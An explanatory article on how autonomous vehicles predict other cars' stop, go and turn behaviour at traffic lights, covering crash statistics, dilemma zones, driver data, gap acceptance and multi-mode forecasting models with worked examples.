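# How autonomous vehicles predict other vehicles' movements at traffic lights, and what this does for collision avoidance

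## What has to be predicted at a traffic light

A large part of an autonomous vehicle's driving task is to keep out of places that something else is about to occupy. On an open road, its software can often assume that nearby vehicles will hold their lane and speed for the next few seconds. That assumption routinely fails at traffic lights, where cars slow down with nothing in front of them and queues start to move. A car approaching a yellow light may stop or continue, and its position four seconds later will be quite different depending on which it does.

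Adding the colour of the light to a forecasting model, or removing it, changes the forecasts a great deal in some experiments and hardly at all in others, even though the colour seems an obvious clue to what a vehicle will do. Understanding why takes some background on how autonomous vehicles work, what a signal permits and how researchers score a forecast.

Intersections account for a large share of the harm on roads. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety*, 42,514 people died in traffic in the United States in 2022, 12,036 of them in crashes that involved an intersection (driveways included) and 4,204 in crashes at a signalized one. The best figures for crashes of every severity come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and count vehicles, not crashes. In its *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, half of the 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported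 crashes were in crashes at or related to an intersection. About half of those, 2.7 million, were at a junction with a traffic signal. Intersections' share of crashes is probably a little lower than their share of vehicles, since a car that runs off the road away from an intersection often crashes alone.

Predicting every red-light runner would still leave a vehicle with most of the problem, because even on FHWA's count, which is higher than that of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), about 70% of deaths at signalized intersections did not involve anyone running a red light. FHWA counts 1,272 red-light-running deaths in 2022. *Red light running*, by Hu at IIHS, a research body that insurers fund, reports 1,086 deaths and more than 135,000 injuries in 2023. At least part of the gap probably comes from different counting rules. Verra Mobility (2026), a company that sells enforcement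 cameras, quotes a newer IIHS figure of 1,119 deaths in 2024, up from 711 in 2014. That is just under 3% of the 39,254 traffic deaths that NHTSA's *Children* (2026) reports for 2024.

### From sensors to brakes

The usual design splits driving into four tasks, each using the output of the one before. Perception turns camera images, radar returns and laser-scanner points into a list of nearby road users, with their positions, sizes and speeds, and of traffic lights, with their colours and the lanes they govern. Forecasting uses that list, a few seconds of history and usually a detailed map to estimate where each road user will be at a series of future moments. Planning chooses the vehicle's own path and speed to stay clear of those positions. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some recent systems merge several or all of these tasks into one neural network.

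The cycle repeats several times a second, so a poor forecast does no harm if a better one replaces it before the vehicle is committed to a manoeuvre. But errors at one stage carry over to the next. If the perception system misidentifies a green light as red, the forecast may be that a queue will stay stopped when it is about to drive off.

Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *IntTrajSim*, list what affects a driver's behaviour at a signal: the surrounding vehicles, the light, the lane markings and stop lines, the car's own motion so far, and how much attention the driver gives to each of these, which alcohol or a phone can reduce to nothing. Classical traffic simulators use a simpler rule, in which only the first car in a lane reacts to the light and every car behind it reacts to the car in front. Ranjan and colleagues reject this rule because real drivers have to watch both, but they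 assume this rather than measure it, since they trained their own model on simulated traffic. The simpler rule is still partly reasonable, because for most cars in a queue, the motion of the car ahead already provides much of the information that the colour of the light would add.

### What a signal permits, and what it leaves open

A signal phase is a period in which a given set of movements has green, plus the yellow and clearance time that follow. Clearance time is a short interval of red that lets the junction empty before anyone else gets green. Signal timing means when the current light will change and what comes next. A vehicle's cameras can detect the light's colour but not its timing, because a light that has been green for twenty seconds looks the same as one that will turn yellow in half a second.

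Signals exist largely because of conflict points, FHWA's term for places where paths separate, cross or join. From here on, the term refers only to crossings and merges, which matter most for avoiding collisions. A signal gives most pairs of movements that share a conflict point their turns at different times, though it cannot remove the point itself.

Where traffic drives on the right, left turns complicate prediction. *Evaluation of Change and Clearance Intervals Prior to the Flashing Yellow Arrow*, from the US Transportation Research Board, distinguishes two kinds. In a protected left turn, marked by a green arrow, the driver has the exclusive right-of-way. In a permissive left turn, marked by a plain round green or a flashing yellow arrow, the driver may go only after yielding to oncoming vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Many junctions offer both within a single signal cycle, and some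 switch between them by time of day. According to NHTSA, 11% of the vehicles in one- and two-vehicle crashes are turning left, compared with 4% turning right, and the left-turning share rises to 14% in injury crashes.

A vehicle waiting to turn left cannot see the signal facing oncoming traffic, but it can infer something about that signal from its own. Caltrans' *Steady (Stop-And-Go) Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), the California edition of a chapter in the federal signal manual, requires that through traffic opposite a protected left turn face red, and that through traffic opposite a permissive one face green or steady yellow. So a vehicle with a green arrow can infer that oncoming cars are supposed to stop. A vehicle making a permissive turn, without a green arrow, can infer only that oncoming cars have green or yellow, and predicting their movements depends on which.

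Human drivers also make this kind of inference, and sometimes make an error that engineers call the yellow trap. A driver waiting in the junction to turn left on a permissive green sees the light go yellow, assumes that oncoming traffic also has a yellow and is about to stop, and turns. But some signals keep the oncoming light green for longer, so an oncoming car can arrive at full speed with the right of way. The manual mostly forbids this sequence. Where left-turning drivers share a signal head with through traffic, they may not get a yellow unless the opposing approach gets one at the same moment. The federal text makes exceptions for awkward junctions and for occasional interruptions of the normal sequence, if a sign warns drivers about the extended green. California does not allow the signs. A forecasting model could make the same mistake as the driver if it used the vehicle's own light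 to infer the oncoming one.

Vehicles may also move during a red light. On a round red, American drivers may generally turn right after a full stop, unless a sign forbids it, so a car at the front of the right-hand lane may pull out at any moment. Hu points out that a driver who entered the junction before the red and is still waiting there to turn left has broken no rule. That driver still has to clear the junction. Some drivers also run the red light. Hu cites a count at 19 intersections without cameras, in four states, that found 3.2 violations per hour at each. Violations are rare per car, but a fleet that crosses thousands of junctions a day will encounter them regularly.

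### Scoring a forecast

A trajectory forecast lists a vehicle's predicted positions at successive times, up to a final moment called the horizon. Horizons are mostly between two and eight seconds. Because a driver's actions are uncertain, most models predict several alternative futures, or modes, usually with a probability for each. Ranjan and colleagues' model forecasts two seconds ahead and allows for 25 modes. They say it needs more than one because a driver who sees a red light may slow down early, brake late and stop near the line, or not brake at all.

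To score a forecast, researchers compare it with a recording of what the vehicle actually did. Write $y_t$ for the true position at time step $t$, and $\hat y_t^k$ for the position in mode $k$. With $T$ time steps, the average and final displacement errors of that mode are

$$\text{ADE}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t^k - y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE}_k = \lVert \hat y_T^k - y_T\rVert .$$

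minADE and minFDE are the smallest average and final displacement errors among all the modes, so only the closest mode counts. The miss rate is the share of cases in which every mode misses the true trajectory by more than a set limit, which each benchmark chooses for itself.

In this example, a car approaches a light at 15 m/s (54 km/h, or 34 mph) and drives straight through. A model outputs two modes, and the table shows the distance travelled after each second.

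| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the car did | 15 m | 30 m | 45 m | 60 m | | |
| Mode "goes" | 14 m | 28 m | 42 m | 56 m | 2.5 m | 4 m |
| Mode "stops" | 15 m | 28 m | 38 m | 43 m | 6.5 m | 17 m |

The "goes" mode is off by 1, 2, 3 and 4 m, which averages 2.5 m. It has a smaller error than "stops" on both measures, so minADE is 2.5 m and minFDE is 4 m. If the limit for a miss is 2 m at the final position, this case is a miss, even though the model correctly predicted that the vehicle would go and only underestimated its speed. With a limit of 5 m, it is a hit.

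Neither minADE nor minFDE takes probabilities into account. Suppose two models predict the same trajectories, but one gives "goes" a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%. Both get the same scores, although a planner that relied on the second would plan for the car to stop. A model that always predicts one stopping future and one going future can therefore score well without any information about the light's colour. Adding the colour may make the model much better at picking between the two while barely changing minADE and minFDE.

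Averages over many vehicles can also hide an effect. If knowing the colour of the light cut the final error from 17 m to 4 m for one car in fifty and made no difference for the others, which were parked, in mid-block or stuck behind another vehicle, the average error would fall by only 26 cm. The light would seem to matter little unless the affected cars were examined separately.

Ranjan and colleagues have a different complaint about distance errors, that they don't measure what traffic engineers worry about. A predicted path can lie close to the recorded one and still cross the stop line on red. So the researchers let their model drive simulated cars through a junction and count red-light violations, stops in the middle of the junction, failures to set off on green, near-collisions (two vehicles less than a second from impact), hard braking, and cars rolling backwards, which these models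 apparently do in situations they cannot generalize to.

### A left turn on yellow

In this example, an autonomous vehicle is waiting to turn left on a permissive green. The car from the table is approaching from the opposite direction at 15 m/s and is 45 m from its stop line when the light turns yellow. The light turns yellow for both directions at once, so this is not a yellow trap, and it stays yellow for 3.5 s. The turn would cross the oncoming car's path at a conflict point 10 m past that car's stop line. If the autonomous vehicle goes, it will occupy the conflict point from 2 s to 4 s after the yellow starts.

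If the oncoming car holds its speed, it crosses its stop line after 3 s, half a second before the red. It reaches the conflict point, 55 m away, after about 3.7 s, when the turning vehicle would still be there. If the oncoming car stops at the line, the turn is safe. Either could happen, because the 45 m to the line is slightly less than an unhurried stop takes at that speed. But if the turning vehicle waits, it may have to finish its turn after the light has gone red, when cross traffic is about to get green.

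Watching the oncoming car is of limited help to the turning vehicle. The oncoming driver needs about a second to react to the yellow, and in the table both modes put the car 28 m along at second 2. A braking car would be measurably slower by then, but the turning vehicle has to decide before second 2, when it would enter the conflict point.

An autonomous vehicle turning across oncoming traffic sees only its own signal, so it needs to know whether the oncoming driver has a yellow light and how much of the yellow is left. A warning a few seconds earlier that the light was about to change might have been more useful than either. The vehicle also needs to know whether the oncoming car will go straight or turn off before the conflict point, whether other cars in that lane affect what its driver can do, and whether the driver would brake on seeing another vehicle edge into the turn. Because it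 cannot be certain of any of this, it needs to know how likely a stop by the oncoming car must be for the turn to be reasonable.

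## What physics and traffic rules say about who will stop

A moving car cannot stop at once, and the distance it needs puts some futures out of reach. While the driver reacts, for a time $t$, the car keeps its speed $v$ and covers $vt$. If the driver then brakes at a constant rate $a$, the car takes $v/a$ seconds to stop, at an average speed of $v/2$, so it travels another $v^2/2a$. The stopping distance is

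$$d_{\text{stop}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

In the left-turn example, the oncoming car was travelling at 15 m/s and was 45 m from its stop line when the light turned yellow. With a reaction time of 1 s and firm but comfortable braking at 3 m/s², the car would travel 15 m before braking and 37.5 m while braking. It therefore needs 52.5 m to stop comfortably, 7.5 m more than it has. The driver can still stop at the line by braking harder. With 30 m left after the reaction time, this requires $15^2/(2 \times 30) = 3.75$ m/s², which is well within what a car can do on a dry road. A driver who keeps the same speed would enter just before the red, so either choice is plausible.

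### The dilemma zone

Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960), in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, worked out what happens when a driver must either stop or be completely across before the red. They were researchers at General Motors, and they suspected that some signals gave drivers an impossible choice. If the yellow lasts $Y$ seconds, the junction is $w$ metres across and the car is $L$ metres long, a car that holds its speed gets clear in time only if it starts no farther away than

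$$d_{\text{go}} = vY - (w + L).$$

If $d_{\text{go}}$ is smaller than $d_{\text{stop}}$, there is a stretch of road between the two where a driver is too close to stop comfortably and too far away to clear the junction. This is the dilemma zone. A driver caught in it can try accelerating, but that means speeding if the car is already at the limit, and with a short enough yellow even full throttle isn't enough. The zone disappears when the two distances are equal, which gives the shortest acceptable yellow:

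$$Y_{\min} = t + \frac{v}{2a} + \frac{w+L}{v}.$$

For a car at 45 mph (72 km/h) and a junction 65 feet (20 m) across, Gazis and colleagues calculated that the yellow should last about 4.3 s, assuming braking at half the acceleration of gravity, which they describe as a very hard stop. They also timed real signals on roads around Detroit and found that nearly every yellow was shorter than the formula required, even with such hard braking. Two of the three researchers returned to the subject decades later. In *A review of the yellow interval dilemma*, Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996) concluded that the dilemma may go away if engineers apply the formula at the speed limit.

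Many American engineers now use the formula's first two terms for the yellow and the third for the red clearance time. A since-superseded edition of FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* describes this as typical, at least in states where a driver only has to enter the junction before the red. Engineers usually assume a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 10 feet per second squared, or about 3 m/s². At 15 m/s, this gives a yellow of $1 + 15/6 = 3.5$ s, as in the example. So no car travelling at 15 m/s is in a dilemma zone at that junction, provided that it only has to enter before the red.

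The rules for entering an intersection on yellow vary by US state. McGee, Moriarty and colleagues (2011), in *Guidelines for Timing Yellow and Red Intervals at Signalized Intersections*, counted 37 states where drivers could enter at any time during the yellow. In four (Louisiana, Rhode Island, Tennessee and West Virginia), drivers could enter only if they would clear the intersection before the red. The other nine allowed entry only when stopping was impossible or unsafe.

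The table shows the results for a car travelling at 15 m/s that needs 52.5 m to stop. The car is 5 m long and the junction is 20 m across. Each distance is how far the car is from the stop line when the yellow starts.

| Yellow | If the car must enter before red | If the car must be clear before red |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | Dilemma from 45 to 52.5 m | Dilemma from 20 to 52.5 m |
| 3.5 s | No dilemma | Dilemma from 27.5 to 52.5 m |
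| 4.0 s | No dilemma; either choice works from 52.5 to 60 m | Dilemma from 35 to 52.5 m |
| 5.5 s | No dilemma; either choice works from 52.5 to 82.5 m | No dilemma; either choice works from 52.5 to 57.5 m |

With a 3.5 s yellow, the car at 45 m may legally go in most states, but in four states it is in the middle of a dilemma zone. If it goes, its rear bumper leaves the junction 4.7 s after the yellow started, more than a second into the red. This is usually less dangerous than it sounds, because McGee and colleagues found that the first car in a waiting queue takes about 1.1 s to start moving after its light turns green, and about 4.1 s to reach the nearest conflict point.

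A forecasting model therefore needs the length of the yellow as an input, and agencies set it in different ways. Some use the formula, some divide the speed in miles per hour by ten to get the length in seconds, and some give every signal in their area the same yellow. Later experiments test forecasts that use the time at which the light will change.

It is less clear that drivers adjust to the length of the yellow. *Driver Response to the Amber Phase of Traffic Signals*, an early study of five intersections, found no support for the popular idea that drivers treat a long yellow as extra green. If that is right, a longer yellow has little effect on how many drivers go and mostly changes how many of them are caught by the red. The consultancy Kittelson, in *How long should a yellow light be*, considers the question open. It also notes that the 1960 formula was for cars going straight at constant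 speed. Turning drivers often slow down well before the yellow, so a car slowing near a signal may be about to turn rather than stop.

### What drivers actually do

Better timing can remove the dilemma zone, but at every yellow, even a perfectly timed one, drivers at the same speed and distance from the light make different choices. Engineers call the stretch of road where this happens the indecision zone, and usually define it as the distances at which between 10% and 90% of drivers stop. Many papers call both zones "dilemma zones" (type I and type II, respectively), which causes much confusion.

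McGee and colleagues measured it from 328 hours of video at 83 approaches in five states. They looked at the last car to go through and the first to stop, which excluded drivers forced to stop by the car in front. They calculated each car's travel time to the line by dividing its distance from the line by its speed when the yellow began. The middle column below converts these times into distances for a car at 15 m/s.

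| Time to the line at start of yellow | Distance at 15 m/s | Drivers who stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 30 m | 4.7% |
| 2.5 s | 37.5 m | 7.9% |
| 3.0 s | 45 m | 17.7% |
| 3.5 s | 52.5 m | 37.6% |
| 4.0 s | 60 m | 56.4% |
| 4.5 s | 67.5 m | 73.8% |
| 5.0 s | 75 m | 86.9% |
| 5.5 s | 82.5 m | 93.1% |

The oncoming car in the example is 3.0 s from its stop line, so the chance that it stops is roughly 18%. The best single guess is that it will go, but that guess would be wrong more than one time in six.

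The share of drivers who stop rises gradually with distance, over about 45 m of road, rather than jumping from none to all at 52.5 m as it would if everyone followed the stopping-distance formula. Part of this spread comes from differences between sites, because a driver 60 m away could legally go at some signals but not at others. About three quarters of the stopping drivers whose braking McGee and colleagues measured had a yellow longer than 4 s, so the figures may understate the share of drivers who stop at a signal with a 3.5 s yellow.

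Speed affects drivers' decisions to stop less than the formula implies. With braking at 3 m/s², the formula gives a comfortable stopping distance equal to about 2.9 s of travel at 25 mph and about 5.1 s at 55 mph. But the distance at which 90% of drivers chose to stop, also measured in travel time, rose only from 5.1 s to 5.3 s between those speeds. One reason is that fast drivers brake harder. Those who stopped from 50–60 mph averaged 3.6 m/s², against 2.5 m/s² for those who stopped from 20–30 mph. A model that assumes one comfortable braking rate for everyone will therefore be inaccurate for both groups.

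The average driver's brake lights came on 1.00 s after the yellow, which matches the reaction time in the example, and 15% of drivers took longer than 1.33 s.

Some of the remaining variation comes from differences between drivers. *Investigating Personalized Driving Behaviors in Dilemma Zones* (2024) compares drivers who reached top speeds of 90 to 100 km/h. One seldom stopped if the light turned yellow when the car was within 70 m of the line, while another was willing to brake even at 40 m. The drivers who went through tended to speed up. If the car in the example accelerated at 1 m/s² after its driver reacted, it would reach the conflict point at about 3.5 s instead of 3.7 s. Nearby cars also affect the decision. In focus groups that FHWA describes, drivers said they watched whether the car in front would go through and worried about being hit from behind if they stopped.

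Knowing the driver may therefore help. *VISTA-DZ* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that used the three seconds of motion before the yellow light and a written profile of the driver. An AI system that handles both images and text wrote the profile from plots and statistics of the driver's earlier approaches to yellow lights. On simulator data from 20 drivers, the model predicted stop or go correctly 93.3% of the time, and 90.2% for drivers left out of its training. Those drivers still had profiles, which drew on how often they had gone through before. An autonomous vehicle has no such history for an unfamiliar driver, so the result is more relevant to a system inside the driver's own car.

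### Gaps for left turns

An autonomous vehicle going straight on has the opposite problem when an oncoming car is waiting to turn left across its path. Here the useful quantity is the gap: the time the waiting driver has before the next oncoming vehicle reaches the path of the turn. Researchers record which gaps drivers accept and which they turn down, and fit a curve such as

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 g)}},$$

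where $g$ is the gap in seconds, $\beta_1$ sets how sharply acceptance rises and $\beta_0$ shifts the curve left or right. The gap that drivers are equally likely to accept or reject is the critical gap, $-\beta_0/\beta_1$.

For *Gap acceptance for vehicles turning left across on-coming traffic*, Ragland, Arroyo and colleagues (2005) filmed five intersections around San Francisco. Drivers accepted no gaps shorter than 3 s and all gaps longer than 12 s. Acceptance reached 15% at 4.1 s, 50% at 6.0 s and 85% at 8.6 s. In the fitted curves, the 50% point varied by intersection, from 5.6 s at one to 7.6 s at the entrance to a shopping plaza.

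The *Highway Capacity Manual*, a standard American reference for traffic engineers, has used a lower number since 1985, a critical headway of 4.5 s for permissive left turns (Ryus, 2020, *Gap Acceptance parameters (critical and follow-up headway)*). A headway runs from one front bumper to the next, so it is slightly longer than the gap between the same two cars, and the real difference between the two figures is slightly larger than it appears. The difference is probably due in part to how Ragland and colleagues counted.

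A cautious driver who turned down five gaps added five rejections to the data, while a bold driver added a single acceptance. A driver who was only waiting for a pedestrian to cross was also counted as rejecting the gap.

A larger study from the National Academies used cameras in ordinary people's cars. At signalized intersections, average accepted gaps ranged from 6.2 to 8.1 s depending on how the opposing turn lanes lined up. The shortest was 0.9 s, so Ragland's 3 s can't be treated as a safe minimum. The researchers could measure fewer than half of the accepted gaps, and many of those they couldn't measure were long. Drivers tended to wait for a clear view. Where opposing turn lanes were most badly misaligned, another waiting car blocked the driver's view in 30% of all gaps but only 7% of accepted ones. To predict such a turn, an autonomous vehicle would have to work out what the other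 driver can see.

In the running example, the gap at the start of the yellow is 3.7 s, which fewer than 15% of the drivers in Ragland's study would have taken. A driver who expects the oncoming car to stop for the yellow may be more willing to take it. An autonomous vehicle's planner has to decide whether to take the gap.

### Predicting the choice first and the path second

Yang, Zhang and Liu (2021) turned this reasoning into a forecasting model in *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections*. The model first estimates whether a car will pass or stop, then predicts a trajectory to match.

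The first step uses a Bayesian network, a way of combining several pieces of evidence into one probability. Some of the evidence bears on what the driver ought to do: how long the light has been yellow, how many seconds away the junction is, and the car's speed relative to the one in front. Call this $C$. The rest, the car's own speed and acceleration, shows what the driver is already doing. Call these $D_1$ and $D_2$. Then

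$$P(\text{pass} \mid C, D_1, D_2) \propto P(\text{pass} \mid C)\, P(D_1 \mid \text{pass})\, P(D_2 \mid \text{pass}),$$

and likewise for stopping. Suppose the situation alone gives an 82% chance of passing, as for the car at 45 m, and the car then starts to slow in a way that is ten times as common among drivers who stop. The odds of passing fall from about 4.6 to 1 to about 0.46 to 1, or a 31% chance.

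Yang and colleagues used 361 recorded approaches to a yellow light on Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles, from the public traffic dataset NGSIM. The network correctly predicted whether a driver would stop 91.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for a simple rule that a driver who can reach the line before the red will go. The rule failed partly because some drivers who could have made it chose to stop. The network's accuracy is averaged over predictions made every tenth of a second through the yellow, and the later ones are easier, so the average probably overstates how accurate it is at the moment the light changes. In one case, a driver began to brake, then accelerated through. In another, the driver sped up, realized the line was too far away, and braked. The network updated its prediction after each change, but it could not have predicted the change at the start of the yellow.

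For the second step, Yang and colleagues assumed that a driver picks the trajectory with the lowest total penalty. Penalties apply to departing from the speed limit, accelerating or braking hard, following too closely and, for a stopping car, being far from the end of the queue. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from recorded driving to the weight drivers seem to give each penalty. They learned separate weights for passing and stopping, using 30 trajectories of each. During each approach, they also adjusted the balance between progress and smoothness to fit the individual driver.

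In a test on 60 other trajectories, the model made a new three-second forecast every half second. Its average error was 0.85 m, compared with 1.75 m for a baseline that assumed constant speed and heading.

Halving the error is a real improvement, but it doesn't measure how much the light contributes, because the baseline leaves out more than the light. It also leaves out the car in front, the braking already under way and the position of the queue, which Yang and colleagues assumed could be predicted accurately. They would have needed to test the same model without the light to isolate its effect.

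The short horizon also makes mistakes look small. Suppose a model predicts that the car in the example will hold its speed, but the driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 3.75 m/s². Over three seconds the average error is only about 1.7 m, even though the model was wrong about whether the car would stop. By the fourth second the forecast is off by 17 m. And because the second step predicts a trajectory only for the likelier choice, a car with an 18% chance of stopping gets a trajectory for going through the light, but the planner would also need the one for stopping.

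### Drivers who do not fit

All of this assumes that drivers see the light and want to obey it. McGee and colleagues measured the reaction times of drivers who braked, so their data leave out anyone who never noticed the yellow. If the driver in the example looks up from a phone two seconds after the light changes, 15 m remain. Stopping at the line then requires braking at 7.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop, even if the driver reacts instantly.

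The data include some red-light runners but can miss or mislabel others. Of the 4,820 cars that McGee and colleagues placed in the indecision zone, 127, or 2.6%, entered on red. Some of those drivers probably misjudged the yellow and others ran the light on purpose, but a roadside camera can't show which. Drivers who arrive well into the red never face a yellow, so they appear in none of these curves. Yang and colleagues counted a car as stopping if it was still more than a set distance from the line when the yellow ended, so a driver who ran the red from beyond that distance would count as having stopped.

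A car's speed and distance from the line can show that it is unlikely to stop, but only late in its approach. A car travelling at speed $v$ that has not begun to brake at distance $d$ from the line must decelerate at a rate of at least $v^2/2d$ to stop there, and this rate rises as the car gets closer. At 15 m/s, the required rate passes 3.9 m/s² when the car is 29 m from the line. About 85% of the stopping drivers in McGee and colleagues' study braked less hard than that. From that point a normal stop is unlikely, whatever the driver's reason for not braking, but the car is less than two seconds from the junction.

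## How a learned model produces several possible futures, including turns

Yang and colleagues decided in advance that a car approaching a yellow light had two possible futures, and they chose which facts to use to tell them apart. Most current forecasting models learn both the possible futures and the relevant facts through training. Engineers repeatedly give the model recorded scenes, compare its forecasts with what the vehicles did next, and adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the error.

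Much of this research uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), which Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. The dataset contains 574 hours of recorded traffic from six American cities. A model receives a map, the state of the traffic lights and one second of road users' movements, and must forecast the next eight seconds of movement for up to eight of those road users.

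Past movement alone gives only a rough forecast. In *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) trained a small LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its only input was five seconds of a single road user's track from another public dataset, Argoverse 2. Over the next six seconds, its average error was 3.11 m, compared with 4.40 m for assuming constant velocity, and its predicted final position was more than 2 m off in 81% of cases. Ettinger and colleagues got much better forecasts by adding the road layout to an LSTM that had used only each vehicle's own track. For vehicles, minADE fell from 2.63 m to 1.54 m and the miss rate from 67% to 32%.

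### From a street scene to vectors

A typical model starts by turning everything in the scene into vectors, or lists of numbers. The *RetroMotion* (2025) model represents past tracks, lane markings and the changing state of the lights as polylines, or chains of points. It places points every tenth of a second along tracks and every half metre along lane markings. A small network converts each polyline into a vector of fixed length. To forecast one vehicle, the model uses the 128 nearest pieces of map and up to 48 neighbouring tracks.

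At this stage each vector describes a single thing, such as one car or one stretch of lane. The model combines them with an operation called attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right)V .$$

For every item in the scene, the model multiplies the item's vector by three tables of learned numbers, which gives a query, a key and a value. An item's query determines which other items it draws on, its key determines which items draw on it, and its value is the information it passes on. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack these vectors, one row per item. The product $QK^\top$ contains a score for each pair of items, which is high when the query of one points in a similar direction to the key of the other. $D$ is the length of the vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. The softmax converts one item's scores $s_j$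 into positive weights that add up to one,

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},$$

and multiplying by $V$ gives an average of the values with those weights.

Suppose that the oncoming car in the left-turn example has a score of 2 for the car ahead of it, 1 for its traffic light and 0 for a parked van. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so most of the information added to the oncoming car's vector comes from the car ahead. Training adjusts the three tables, and the model then calculates new weights for each scene. If the car ahead nearly always supplies the same information as the light, training may do little to raise the light's weight.

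Models repeat this step several times. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing encoder, the part of the model that reads the scene, called QCNet. QCNet updates each vehicle's vector using the vehicle's own past, then the map, then other vehicles, and it runs this whole round twice. Information can therefore travel indirectly. In the first round, a stationary queue can affect the vector of its last car, and in the second, that car's vector can affect the vector of the vehicle approaching from behind.

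The decoder then produces the forecasts, typically starting from $K$ learned queries, one for each future ($K$ is a number here, unrelated to the keys above). It uses attention to gather information from the scene for each query, and small networks convert the result into a trajectory and a confidence score. The WOMD benchmark allows six futures per road user.

### Why the model needs more than one

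Take the oncoming car again, 45 m from its stop line when the light turns yellow. To keep the numbers round, say that after four seconds it has either stopped at the line or gone 60 m. A model with a single forecast $x$, trained to minimize squared error on many such cars of which a share $p$ stop, has an expected error of

$$p\,(x-45)^2 + (1-p)\,(x-60)^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $x = 45p + 60(1-p)$. If half the drivers stop, the best forecast is 52.5 m. That looks like a car that has come to rest inside the intersection, 2.5 m short of the conflict point, when in reality it would be either waiting behind the line or past the conflict point already. With the 18% who stop in McGee and colleagues' data, the forecast moves to 57.3 m, which still matches neither future.

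Having several modes doesn't solve this by itself, because a recording shows only one future for each car. If half the drivers in a given situation stop, each individual recording still shows a stop or a go, with nothing to say what the other modes should have been. Most models therefore use best-of-K training, also known as winner-take-all. In simplified form, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

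$$k^* = \arg\min_k\, d(\hat y^k, y), \qquad \mathcal{L} = d(\hat y^{k^*}, y) - \log p_{k^*},$$

where $y$ is the recorded trajectory, $\hat y^k$ and $p_k$ are the trajectory and probability of mode $k$, and $d$ is a distance or squared distance, depending on the model. Training corrects only the closest trajectory, $k^*$, and raises its probability at the expense of the others. Suppose one mode starts out predicting 50 m and another 56 m. Every recorded stop at 45 m pulls the lower one down and every car that reaches 60 m pulls the higher one up, until one mode predicts stopping and the other going.

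### Side effects of best-of-K training

This method is good at producing varied trajectories but worse at giving them sensible probabilities. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, show that it behaves much like K-means, a standard method for dividing data into clusters. K-means tends to split one large cluster into several when it is given more clusters than it needs. Many forecasting models have this excess, because they predict 64 futures and then select five or six.

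A car might have a 40% chance of turning right and a 60% chance of going straight. If the model splits the turn into ten slightly different modes of 4% each, and the straight path into six modes of 10% each, the six most probable modes all go straight. A planner given only those six would receive no prediction of the right turn, despite its 40% probability.

Wu and colleagues measured how much this matters using Wayformer, a widely used model, on the nuScenes dataset. Keeping the five most probable of its 64 trajectories gave a minFDE of 8.29 m. Merging neighbouring trajectories into five clusters, weighted by probability, reduced it to 3.05 m. So the 64 trajectories mostly included an accurate one, but the probabilities didn't reliably identify it. On WOMD, merging also more than halved minFDE, but it raised the miss rate from 70% to 76%. One possible reason is that a weighted average of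 several trajectories can land between them, as the 52.5 m forecast did. Another remedy keeps the trajectories unchanged and retrains only the probabilities, counting neighbouring trajectories as partly correct for each recording. That cut Wayformer's minFDE by 31% on nuScenes but only 6% on WOMD.

Zhou and colleagues instead have the decoder produce its modes in order, with each one drawing on those before it. If the first mode has the car going through the light, a later one can cover stopping. Training rewards the earliest mode that is close enough to the recording, even if a later one is closer, and the model learns to assign low confidence to the rest. Compared with best-of-K training of the same decoder, this rule reduced the miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6%, while minFDE rose from 1.15 m to 1.19 m. Both changes are small, but their directions are consistent with the model giving up a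 little precision for coverage.

The more obvious alternative to best-of-K training is to train all the modes at once, by maximizing the probability that the whole mixture gives to the recorded trajectory. Wu and colleagues warn that this often makes the modes collapse into near-copies of one another. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe got it to work on WOMD in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026). They trained the same model, DONUT, both ways, then chose six endpoints from each model's predicted distribution to cover as many likely outcomes as possible. The miss rate was 10.4% with best-of-K training and 9.0% with the best version of the alternative. But in preliminary tests on Argoverse 2, that version tended to overfit (to learn peculiarities of its training scenes that don't carry over to new ones), so it may not suit every dataset.

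### Predicting a turn

At a junction, a model has to predict which way a car will go as well as whether it will stop. The approach lane is a strong clue, since a car in a left-turn lane has few other legal options. High speed close to a corner makes a turn unlikely. A car that takes a right-hand corner with a radius of 10 m, at a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², is travelling at $\sqrt{3 \times 10} \approx 5.5$ m/s. A car still doing 15 m/s at 20 m before the corner would have to brake hard, at almost 5 m/s², to slow to that speed. Low speed is much more ambiguous, since a car that has slowed to 6 m/s might be about to turn, stop for the light, or let a pedestrian cross.

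Turn indicators could help separate these cases. *MultiPath++* (2021) uses the state of the turn signals as an input. But Ettinger and colleagues describe the WOMD vehicle records as consisting of position, size, heading and velocity, so a model trained only on the public data probably has to infer the turn from the lane and the motion.

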